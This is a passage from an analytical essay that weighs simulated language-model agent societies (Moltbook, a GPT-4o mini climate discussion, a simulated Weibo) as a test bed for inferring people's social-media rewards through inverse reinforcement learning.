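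In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook agents' posts and comments with the short descriptions that agents publish of themselves. They measured how similar each post or comment was in meaning to its author's description, and set a threshold that only 5% of randomly matched pairs would exceed. Just 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded it. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents ignored their instructions. In the dataset, 57% of all posts were standard messages for trading a digital token, which would hardly resemble any agent's description. A public description may also differ from the private instructions that control an agent, so testing an inferred reward against documents requires the instructions themselves.

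### Language-model agents as a test bed

AI agents could also help with the recovery test, because a researcher can assign them a reward and check whether the method recovers it. *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) describes a suitable environment, in which 30 agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model, discussed climate change for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent took three actions, choosing from public posts, comments, private messages and doing nothing, and also voted on other agents' public messages. Each agent therefore took about 45 actions, comparable to the average of 36 messages in the propaganda study.

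They defined five rewards: for social interaction, finding information, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. The reward for self-presentation is

$$R = (1-\beta)\,\frac{\text{posts}}{\text{actions}} + \beta F$$

where $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the average number of likes minus dislikes per post. At $\beta = 0$, the agent gains only from posting, and at $\beta = 1$ it gains only from approval. This is close to the distinction between a person who enjoys posting and one who wants attention, and here a researcher can set it exactly. If inverse reinforcement learning can't tell agents with $\beta = 0$ from agents with $\beta = 1$, we should doubt its ability to make the same distinction between people. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu didn't try to infer the rewards from the agents' logs, so this test has still to be done.

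Agents in such a test may fail to pursue the rewards they are given. Rewards for finding information were the easiest to learn, whereas those for social interaction and coordination were harder because they depend on what other agents do. Agents also scored well on emotional support, largely because most of them were positive towards each other. An inference method might therefore conclude that an agent seeks support when the agents around it are simply being positive. To separate errors in the method from agents' failure to pursue their rewards, a researcher should first run the test on simple simulated accounts that pursue their rewards exactly as the model assumes, and only then on language-model agents. Models newer than GPT-4o mini may also pursue a stated reward more reliably.

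A pass would be evidence about people only if the agents respond to social cues as people do. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested this with 558 agents on a simulated version of Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter. They varied how many posts an agent saw at once, from about 7 to about 33, and what its instructions included about typical behaviour. With nothing about typical behaviour in the instructions, the odds that an agent would like or share an unpopular post were 73% lower when it saw the most posts than when it saw the fewest. People also respond to a smaller share of posts when they have more to read.

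Agents were also much more likely to respond to popular posts. Peng and colleagues say this is consistent with a bandwagon effect, but they didn't assign popularity at random. All 558 agents ran on the same language model, so a post that appealed to one would probably appeal to the others even if they couldn't see how many likes it had.

When the instructions said that reposting was the norm, reposts rose from under 2% of responses to between 62% and 83%. A single statement in an agent's instructions can thus change its behaviour more than most feedback would, and an observer with only the log would have to attribute the change to a difference in reward.

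These results concern how agents react to other users' posts. How agents react to feedback on their own posts matters more for inferring motives, but the evidence on that is weak. Feng and colleagues followed about 148,000 Moltbook agents and report that agents post more after their most upvoted post. The share of an agent's posts that came after it was about 60% for the most popular agents and about 35% for less popular ones. But if upvotes had no effect and the most upvoted post were equally likely to be any of an agent's posts, this share would average 33% for an agent with three posts and almost 50% for one with very many. Some of the pattern may therefore arise because popular agents post more. This doesn't explain a share as high as 60%, but early posts may have attracted more votes while the site was new, which would also raise the share.

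*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked at what Moltbook agents write instead of how much. It compared successive groups of an agent's posts and found that later posts didn't become more similar to the earlier ones that had earned the most upvotes. The agents often had little feedback to learn from. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 54% of Moltbook posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes.

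A test on language-model agents could show that a method fails, or that it works on agents that pursue an explicit reward, but not that it works on people. People may be more sensitive to feedback than these agents, and they have other motives that nobody has written down.
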